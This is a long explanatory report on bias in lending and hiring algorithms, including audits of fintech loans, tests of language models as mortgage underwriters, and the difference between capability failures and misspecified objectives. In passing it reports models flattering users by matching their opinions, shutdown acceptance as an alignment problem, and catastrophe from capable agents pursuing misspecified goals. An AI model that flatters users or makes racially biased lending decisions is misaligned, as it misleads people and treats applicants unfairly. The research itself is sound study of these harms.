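| 2% | 600 | 200 | Approve |
| 8% | 300 | 400 | Approve |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | Refuse |
| **Approval rate** | 90% | 60% | |
| **Default rate among borrowers** | 4% | 6% | |

The lender applied one cut-off to everyone and made no errors, yet approval rates alone could suggest that it is too hard on B, and default rates alone that it is too easy on B. B's borrowers default more often because the default rate is an average over all borrowers, including those whose risk is far below the cut-off, and B has fewer very safe borrowers to bring its average down. This problem is called inframarginality, and it means that only the borrowers at the margin, whom the lender almost refused, show how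 strict it was.

Default rates can also hide a real double standard. If each group gains 100 applicants with a 9% risk of default, and the lender approves those in A but refuses those in B, the default rate becomes 4.5% in A and stays at 6% in B. B's higher default rate makes the lender appear more lenient towards B, even though it holds B to a stricter standard.

### Becker's test by profit

Gary Becker's outcome test, introduced earlier as a comparison of repayment rates, can compare profits instead. Comparing profits works better when a lender sets each borrower's interest rate individually, because riskier borrowers then pay higher rates, which should make up for their extra defaults. If the lender judges risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same, even if one group defaults more.

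Take a one-year loan on which the lender loses everything if the borrower defaults. With a default probability p and an interest rate r, the expected return is

(1 − p)(1 + r) − 1.

A lender that wants to earn 8% must charge 12.5% to a borrower with a 4% risk and 14.9% to one with a 6% risk. If it mistakes the 6% borrower for a 4% one, it charges 12.5% and earns only 5.8%. If it makes the opposite mistake, it earns 10.3%. An unusually low return on loans to a group therefore suggests that the lender has underestimated the group's risk and charged too little, while a high return suggests that it has charged too much.

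The test assumes a competitive market and a risk-neutral lender, meaning one that wants the same expected return on risky and safe loans. A lender that demands extra profit for taking risks would earn more from a riskier group without misjudging anyone. An auditor also needs repayment histories, which lenders rarely share, so most research on mortgages has relied on other methods.

### Earlier studies of mortgage lending

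Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages for which someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy some of these mortgages and take on the risk, and the Federal Housing Administration insures others. A lender that passes on the risk has little reason to charge a riskier borrower more than the buyer or insurer requires. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with large minority populations, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. In an earlier version of the paper (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), they put the gap on first-purchase mortgages at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points).

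Automation reduced this gap only in part of the market. Online "fintech" lenders had gaps similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on FHA mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. The 2019 version estimates that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but finds no discrimination in approvals by fintechs.

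Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, likewise associate automated underwriting with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Unlike Bartlett and colleagues, they find that overall costs are almost equal for minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, but they do find gaps in access, even among customers of the same loan officer. Bhutta and colleagues attribute less of the disparity in refusals to differential treatment than earlier research did. It is therefore uncertain how much disparity human decisions cause, but both studies that compare automated with other lending suggest that automation helps more with approvals than with prices.

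A more accurate default model can also widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change to machine learning. The paper distinguishes two possible causes. A machine-learning model can infer an excluded trait from other inputs, and it can also fit curved relationships that a simpler model treats as straight lines.

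Changing only how closely a model fits the data can change whom it rates as risky, as an invented example shows. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, middle and high credit scores, and 12%, 3% and 2% of them default. The best straight line through these points predicts 10.7%, 5.7% and 0.7%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so predicted risk rises by 1.3 points for people with low scores and falls by 2.7 points for those in the middle. A group with many low scorers does worse under the flexible model, even though the model has no information about anyone's group and its predictions are correct.

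In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) study noise in credit data. As with the noisy test scores described earlier, an accurate model gives good applicants with short credit histories scores close to the average, so a lender with a strict cut-off may refuse people it would have accepted if they had fuller files. Sargeant and colleagues point out that sending uncertain cases to staff would make these applicants wait longer and depend more on the habits of individual loan officers.

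### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues, who include Robert Bartlett of the mortgage study, obtained data that outside researchers seldom see. A large American fintech platform gave them all the inputs to its underwriting model and the monthly repayments on 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans from 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The platform did not know its customers' race or gender, so it had estimated the probability of each from their names, with a method that American regulators also use.

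For each group, the team added up the money lent and the monthly repayments, then calculated the internal rate of return. This is the annual interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the day of the loan, equal the amount lent.

| Group | Average annual interest rate | Default rate | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
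| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid about the same rates as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. Men paid almost the same rates as women but defaulted more often. By Becker's test, the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk and women too much.

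Risk aversion could have explained this only if Black borrowers and men had been safer, so that the platform wanted less profit from them. The platform does price loans to earn more from riskier borrowers. It measures risk by the cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan it expects never to recover:

(1/P₀) × Σ f(t) × (P_t − R_t).

Here P₀ is the original loan, f(t) the probability of default in month t, P_t the amount still owed in that month, and R_t the amount the lender expects to recover. Coots and colleagues checked the platform's own profit targets for each loan and found that they were among the highest for Black borrowers and men. These groups also had among the largest actual losses. Allowing for risk aversion therefore makes the low returns harder to explain.

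Comparison shopping might also explain the pattern. If Black applicants and men were more likely to turn down expensive offers, the loans they accepted would be cheaper. The team tested this on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 by predicting the return on each approved loan from its size, interest rate and the applicant's risk, as if everyone had accepted the first offer. The same gaps appeared. This check is weaker than the one for risk aversion because the team had to extrapolate from people who took loans, and only 14.7% of approved applicants in those years accepted an offer.

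The best-supported explanation is miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual default rates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it noticeably underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. To look for the same error in the platform's score, the researchers compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, since the rate should rise with that score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

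A model without group information has to average over the groups, as in the earlier example with noisy test scores, so its predictions are least accurate for the smaller group. Suppose that 10% of the people with identical files are Black and default 16% of the time, while the other 90% default 10% of the time. The average, 10.6%, is 5.4 percentage points too low for the Black borrowers but only 0.6 points too high for everyone else. Something missing from the file must cause the difference in default rates. Coots and colleagues suggest that it might be access to help from family and friends during hard times, but they could not identify the cause. The substitute model learned from other loans in the same 2019 set, so its errors, unlike some of those in the subprime default models, cannot come from changes in the economy after training.

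Adding the estimated race and gender probabilities to the model's inputs made its predictions match actual defaults for every group. Coots and colleagues estimated how switching to this model would change the platform's decisions.

| Group | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 | Little change |
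| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | Little change |

Adding race and gender hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. The chance that it gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer was 66.5% without them and 66.7% with them. A developer who looked only at this figure would see no reason to worry about the model without them, although its errors cost women money. When Coots and colleagues wrote, American fair-lending law prohibited the correction because it used race and gender, but leaving them out meant charging equally risky people different rates.

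### Applicants the audit could not cover

These results contradict the common view that lenders overcharge Black borrowers relative to their risk, but support the same view for women. They fit other research that Coots and colleagues cite, in which consumer credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women in the subprime market. They do not conflict with the mortgage study by Bartlett and colleagues, which covered a different product and used a different method. Black borrowers still paid more on average than white borrowers, and the audit does not address what caused their higher default rate.

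The audit measures returns only on loans that were made. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could therefore refuse minority applicants at random, offer the rest fair prices and still pass the test. The test would also miss good applicants refused because of short credit histories.

An accurate model with a single cut-off can also refuse very different shares of the people in each group who would have repaid. In the inframarginality example, 944 of the 1,000 applicants in A and 884 of those in B would repay if given a loan. The lender refuses 80 of these people in A (8%) and 320 in B (36%), so those in B are about four times as likely to be refused. This happens even though the lender has judged everyone's risk correctly and charging each borrower a fair price would produce equal returns.

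The audit gives some indirect evidence about applicants near the cut-off. The corrected model would approve fewer Black applicants, so the platform probably already accepts some whom it would refuse if it knew their race. Human prejudice is also less likely to have distorted these data than the records of loan officers, who can act on facts missing from the file. But borrowers choose whether to accept an offer, partly for reasons the platform does not record. People who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal, appear in neither dataset.

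### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Some researchers have asked LLMs to make lending decisions directly. This is not standard practice at banks, as Cook and Kazinnik (2025) acknowledge in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. Their experiment and others like it show what could happen if a lender used a general-purpose model without precautions.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, using six versions of each to combine two races with three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application described the applicant as Black rather than white, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had the same effect on approval. The racial gaps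 were larger for applicants with low scores. For a Black borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

All eight models in the study, available in April 2024, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval varied more, partly because some models approved almost everyone. When the team replaced the stated race with distinctively Black or white names, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approval and 0.10 points in interest. Naming a city with many Black residents instead of one with few raised the interest rate by 0.06 points but did not significantly affect approval.

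To see whether differences in risk could justify the higher rates, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores and known repayment records. Without information about race, the model suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers on average, but almost all of this gap disappeared after controlling for credit risk. When the researchers included each borrower's race, a significant gap remained even with those controls. Yet Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. This suggests that the model used race in a way that would not help a lender predict repayment. This evidence is weaker than the fintech audit's because it compares late payments instead of profits, which leaves it open to inframarginality bias.

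Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models from July 2024 on 197 simulated applications. When the prompt included full financial details and the applicant's race, all five charged Black applicants more on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. But when the prompt gave only race and a credit score, one model, Command R, charged them 0.97 points less. Among applicants with low credit scores, Mistral v0.3 was more confident about approving Black applicants than white ones, but it also charged them more. A lender that checked only one prompt or one kind of decision could therefore misjudge the direction of a model's bias.

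Another test replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Mormon church. When applications included full financial details, applicants from Howard paid between 0.01 and 0.16 points more than those from Brigham Young. Religion and other differences between the universities may account for some of this gap.

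Agarwal and colleagues used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. They took mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and matched each area with a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. They then gave four small open models two versions of each of the 8,373 applications, which differed only in the area's income level and minority share of the population. Real lenders had refused all the applicants. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points, with and without extra instructions.

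| Model | No extra instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as a fair-lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

A third instruction, to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. In tests by Bowen and colleagues, however, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions may hide a bias without removing it. They instead altered the models' internal calculations, which reduced the gaps by a third on average.

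The models' reasons for refusing an application also changed with the neighbourhood. Mistral refused both versions at nearly the same rate, but it gave the reason "other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic areas of New York, against 7.7% for the matched white areas. An applicant can do little with such a reason. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained none. These reasons do not seem to copy lenders' habits, since the models cited collateral more often for minority areas, whereas real lenders cite it less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants.

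Agarwal and colleagues warn that the missing credit scores may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. They also sent the prompts in a format the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions. A lender could leave the minority share out of the prompt, though an address might still reveal it.

None of the three studies tested a large model released after 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, but the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the lending audit. Although the two audits used different signals of race, the reversal suggests that a model's bias in one task is a poor predictor of its bias in another, and that lenders would need to test a model on their own loan decisions.

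## Wrong objective or wrong level of ability

Better models would have prevented some of the harm in hiring and lending, but not all of it. An LLM that declares a tie between two unequal candidates needs to be more capable. The health-care algorithm already predicted its label well, but it was trained on the wrong label. A company that confuses these problems may buy a stronger model when it should change the label.

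Capability is how well a system achieves the objective its developers gave it. Misspecification is a systematic difference between that objective and what they intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this distinction for general-purpose AI. A model can fall short of its training objective, but even a model that met it perfectly would go wrong wherever the objective differs from the developers' intent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. It counts both choosing employees for ability, regardless of sex or race, and getting AI agents to accept a shutdown as alignment problems.

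### A test for the cause of a harm

One way to find the cause of a harm is to make the system more capable while keeping its objective fixed. If the harm falls, the system lacked ability. If the harm stays the same or grows, the objective is more likely to be the cause, though there are exceptions.

Some algebra shows why all three results are possible. For people with the same inputs, let f be the model's score, m the average label and t the average true outcome. The model's error, f − t, is the sum of f − m and m − t, so

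(f − t)² = (f − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(f − m)(m − t).

A more capable model brings f closer to m, which shrinks the first term. The second term depends only on the label, so improving the model doesn't change it. The last term is negative when the model's errors offset the label's. Suppose that managers rate one group 10 points too low, and a crude model overestimates those ratings by 4. Its scores are 6 points too low, while those of a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would be 10 points too low, so the harm grows with capability. If the crude model had instead underestimated the ratings by 4, its scores would have been 14 points too low, and a more capable model would have reduced the harm.

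Comparisons between AI models on the market rarely keep the objective fixed. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), researchers ran AI agents eight times on each of 20 tasks. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks, while the four most capable models each did damage on one. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scored 15 models on human-rights scenarios, found much less improvement in more capable models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm. These models also differ in their training data and safety training, so neither comparison isolates capability. A scoring model with a fixed label allows a cleaner test.

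### The argument and its premises

The case for blaming the objective has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does well on its label.
2. The label differs systematically from the goal.
3. That difference hurts people.
4. Therefore, more skill at predicting the same label will not remove the harm.

A better model may reduce the errors that a mediocre one adds, but it will not make the harm disappear.

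All three premises hold for the health-care algorithm. Its cost predictions were well calibrated, costs understated how ill Black patients were, and fewer Black patients got extra care as a result. In other cases one premise fails. For example, if every supervisor rated everyone one point too low, the ratings would differ systematically from performance, but an employer who hired the top-ranked candidates would still choose the same people.

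The third premise is in dispute in the case of social media. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommendation systems work as designed and predict clicks and views very accurately. Those signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than what users would want if they thought about it. Lerman links this mismatch to political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems.

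### How an extra input can make predictions worse

One way to raise a model's capability is to give it more information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. They compare the best possible prediction of the label from inputs X with the best possible prediction from X and an extra input Z. Measured by squared error against the true outcome,

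error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C.

Here G is the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. C is the average covariance between the fuller prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, adding Z worsens predictions of the true outcome whenever it changes them. If C is positive, Z helps only when C is more than half of G.

The promotion example fits this formula exactly. X indicates whether an employee is good at the job, and Z is the employee's group.

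| Inputs used | Squared error against promotions | Squared error against true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 192 | 128 |
| Quality and group | 174 | 146 |

Employees with the same X are equally good, so C is zero, and the model loses on true quality exactly the 18 points it gains on promotions.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for a single input that enters the score linearly. Developers should leave the input out if, among people alike in every other input, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Their formula implies that an input can do damage even when both correlations have the same sign. If living in a certain area adds 4 points to the predicted label, including the area helps only if living there is associated with a true outcome more than 2 points higher.

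Their main example is the use of arrests to predict crime. Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in five in a heavily policed area, and for one in ten elsewhere. Someone who committed 10 offences in the heavily policed area and someone who committed 20 elsewhere would each have two arrests. If both move halfway towards an average of 15 offences the next year, they will commit 12.5 and 17.5 offences, and can expect 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A model that takes the area into account would correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area. A judge who used that prediction to decide whom to detain would therefore detain the person who will commit fewer offences.

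Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They knew who was arrested again but not who had reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. Leaving out the area improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but including it was better if they were clearly more likely to. Arrest records cannot show which assumption is true, so a developer needs some knowledge of how the police work to choose the inputs.

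Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a measure of the true outcome for the health-care algorithm because Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of their patient data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model with fewer inputs identified more of these patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. Past costs help predict future costs, but they also reflect the unequal access to care that made cost a poor label.

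These results do not justify a general preference for simple models. Extra inputs still help when the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The proof by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues holds even if the noise does not average zero. If it averages minus one point, every score is one point too low, but extra inputs still bring the scores closer to the truth. A company that has a label like this and wants better decisions should improve its model.

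### Would a more capable model work out the real goal?

Training a model on a label steers it towards predicting that label, even if the model is capable enough to work out what the company wants and predict that instead. In the promotion example, a model that could identify exactly who was good could give those 800 employees a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Its squared error against the promotion record would be 320, compared with 174 for the model that reproduces the managers' rates, so training would push the scores back towards those rates. Extra ability would go into predicting the managers' decisions more precisely, for example by learning which departments promote fewer people from group B.

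The records may also lack the information needed to infer the goal, because biased and even-handed managers can produce the same promotion totals. A very capable model might flag possible bias and suggest what to measure next, but using those measurements in training would mean changing the label.

The objection is more persuasive for LLMs, which get part of their objective in words. An employer who asks for a "good" sales assistant leaves the model to work out most of what "good" means, and a more capable model may interpret the word better. In the tests by Castleman and colleagues, larger and newer models chose the more qualified candidate more often.

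But a model that can infer the goal will not necessarily act on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem and cites a study in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and told it whether they liked the argument. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. One possible reason is that human raters had rewarded answers they agreed with during training, which taught the model to flatter users instead of assessing their arguments. Such a model could flatter people more effectively if it became better at reading them.

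If developers successfully train a model to follow the intention behind an instruction, greater capability can reduce harm. Those developers have chosen a better objective than the label, but they still need a way to check that the model has identified the intention correctly.

### Consistent and erratic failures

A wrong objective pushes decisions in a consistent direction, whereas some AI failures vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

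error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. If a candidate deserves a score of 70, a screener that always gives 60 has a mean squared error of 100, all from bias. A screener that gives 60 half the time and 80 the other half has the same error, all from variance. Averaging many scores would correct the second screener's error but not the first's.

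Hägele and colleagues asked a model each question at least 30 times in most tests and calculated what share of its error came from variance. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, answered science, general knowledge and safety questions and repaired software. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. When the team compared answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more erratic, although about equally accurate, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer.

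Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion does not extend to models trained on biased labels, because the study's tasks had well-defined correct answers and so, the researchers believe, no meaningful misspecification. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. As models become more capable, variance and departures from the training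 objective should shrink towards zero. The researchers worry that misspecification would then account for most of the error where the objective is poor.

Their measure should also be applied carefully to ordinary credit models, which give the same file the same score every time. Such a model has no variance in their sense, so all its errors count as bias. Some of that bias may come from a poor label and some from poor training, so a consistent error does not prove that the objective is wrong. The result also depends on the standard of comparison, and the model that copies the managers' rates has no bias when measured against promotion records.

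### The dispute over classification

Researchers disagree about whether harm from biased data is a failure of competence. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between harms caused by "misdirected competence" and harms caused by incompetence. They attribute the harms of predictive policing to incompetence, because the models learn shallow or biased associations from their data or have to do practically impossible tasks. They accept that competent systems can also cause social harm, as when a recommendation system successfully maximises clicks and makes its users addicted.

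Shah and colleagues' first example of misalignment is a similar case, decision software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. They call a system misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are those found in the system or its training process, including the training data. They call harms that come from a lack of capability or information "mistakes", and recommend more capable systems as a major part of the remedy for these.

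The paper explains the loan example by saying that part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. This would describe the promotion model that uses the group column. It fits the health-care algorithm less well, since that algorithm had no data on race and its fault was in the cost label. The paper's broader category of "incorrect inputs to the training process" covers both. The paper also defines misalignment as harm that a system causes "knowingly", but it counts unconscious bias as a form of knowledge, so the term does not imply intent.

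In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues object that many discussions of AI harm assume the systems work. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they selected 283 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused the harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, problems after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims by vendors. In one case, Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

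Raji and colleagues argue that people who worry about misspecified objectives assume the industry can build AI systems that carry out any objective it states. They add that audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates across groups and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. Their cases show many ways a system can fail, but can't be used to estimate how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues chose only cases with reported failures.

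Much of this disagreement comes from judging systems by different standards. A policing model can be good at predicting arrests and bad at predicting crime. Raji and colleagues count hospital algorithms that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones as products that do not work, which is true if one judges them by their goal. Everyone in the dispute could accept that such an algorithm fails by that standard and may still predict its label very well.

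Calling the failure "incompetence" suggests improving the model, which will not correct a biased label. Misspecification is therefore the more useful description of harm from such a label. The objection by Raji and colleagues still matters because it concerns the premise that a system predicts its label well, which needs checking for each system. The substitute model in the fintech audit, for instance, could tell a defaulter from a repayer only about two thirds of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement even at predicting default.

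### Why catastrophe may require high capability

Theories of AI catastrophe often assume a very capable system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical account of why. In their model, a designer has true preferences r\* over possible outcomes but can give an AI agent only an approximation, r̂. The agent knows its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected r̂. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them.

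Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two levels of performance. V₀ is the best expected result of a plan chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best expected result when a fully informed agent pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The researchers assume that V̄ is far below V₀, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between them.

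They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if r̂ contains at least D/p bits of information about r\*. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D depends on the threshold V† and on q, which is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the results under the unrelated objective:

D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

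If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. This is because most outcomes will turn out to be out of the agent's reach, so the designer has to identify enough safe ones that the agent can achieve at least one.

This result relies on the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns that one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information required would remain enormous. But they still assume that the clusters are independent of one another, which is not true of real human preferences.

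They also prove that limited capability can be useful, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can supply, there is some r̂ for which an agent that optimises it only gently does better than V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed plans are better than others.

A system that scores loan applicants can do harm through random or simple behaviour, whereas under the conditions above only great competence is dangerous. A robot needs skill to do serious damage, but lending software only has to produce a score below the cut-off, because the bank has already agreed to act on the score. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would refuse about half of the people who would have repaid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly note that limited systems can be hard to control when organisations deploy them widely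 or connect them to important decisions.

A scoring model can also do only a limited kind of harm. At worst, it accepts and rejects the wrong people, while the agent in the theorem can choose among a vast range of plans. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that learns to copy managers' promotion decisions, because Marklund and colleagues treat imitating human actions as a different kind of objective. One can therefore consistently believe that catastrophe would take an extraordinarily capable system and that a simple model can treat thousands of applicants unfairly.

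### Four hard cases

Raji and colleagues cite evidence that face recognition works poorly for women with darker skin, and mention Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. The system has the right label to predict, the identity of the person in the photograph, but predicts it badly for some people. Jha and colleagues point to a lack of demographic diversity in training data. This is a capability failure, because a system that was better at the same objective would make fewer false matches.

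Average accuracy can conceal such a failure. If 95% of test photographs show lighter-skinned people and the system gets 1% of them wrong, it can get 30% of the others wrong and still have an overall error rate of only 2.45%. Developers who look only at the average have little incentive to fix the problem, although a perfect score would require them to. The classification applies only to false matches. A more accurate system might increase any harm from police surveillance, so each harm requires a separate capability test.

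Amazon's résumé tool made nearly random recommendations, which indicates low capability. Its penalty on the word "women's" is harder to classify because the label it was trained to predict is unknown. If that label was biased, a better model would have learned the penalty more precisely.

When applicants have thin credit files, the lender has the right label, repayment, but knows too little about them, so a better way of fitting the same data would not remove the harm. A harm that persists as models improve therefore does not prove that the objective is wrong, and one should also check whether more information about each person would help.

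A harm that grows as a model becomes more accurate does not prove that the model has the wrong objective. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from more accurate default models, although default was a suitable outcome for the lender to predict. The lender's goal conflicted with a fairer distribution of credit, and specifying that goal better would not resolve the conflict.

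Gao and colleagues found that the earlier bias of LLM screeners towards white names had reversed. The models they audited differed in both capability and training, so the finding is not a proper test of capability. But if the earlier bias had come only from a lack of skill, we would expect it to shrink towards zero as models improved, not reverse. The reversal therefore suggests that the objective changed, most likely because of post-training.

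Some of the individual differences may still be erratic, since most of those from Llama-3.1-8B cancelled out in the average. An employer could test this by submitting the same profile, with the same name, many times. If the answers vary, part of the problem is variance, which averaging them would reduce. To separate the effects of capability and post-training, a developer could give a small and a large model the same post-training and repeat the name audit on both.

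## Why scale changes the harm

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and their decisions are independent. Someone who applies to all ten has a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same deterministic model and cut-off, the chance is 50%, because every employer gets the same result. Applicants pass five of the ten screens on average in both cases, but with a shared model, half pass all ten and half pass none. Researchers use the term "systemic exclusion" for rejection by every decision-maker to whom a person applies.

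A shared model also stops opposite biases from cancelling out. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the biases offset each other. If every company used one model that favoured men, a woman would face the same bias everywhere.

Real employers are never fully independent, because they all look at the same qualifications. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and pass each screen 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and pass 20% of the time. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, but 5.4% of people now fail all ten screens, and almost all of them are weak. A high rate of systemic exclusion therefore does not prove a flaw, but sharing does harm when employers make the same mistakes.

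### Employers that use the same vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to another. The study used 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model was therefore trained to find people who resembled existing staff, as a proxy for people who would do the job well. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The paper treats the other 41.8% as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read.

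About 10% of people who applied to four positions failed at all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten failed at all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with the same average rejection rate, those figures would have been only about 3% and 0.02%. Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two companies, although 42 models served more than one company. A more likely cause of the repeated failures is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at every employer.

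When Bommasani and colleagues applied the same method to the audit by Kline and colleagues, exclusion was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent. They suggest that the excess exclusion in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening. But the comparison probably overstates the difference, because real applicants differ in quality, unlike the invented applicants in the audit, and better applicants tend to pass more often everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of quality, so they could not tell how many of the excluded people would have done the jobs well.

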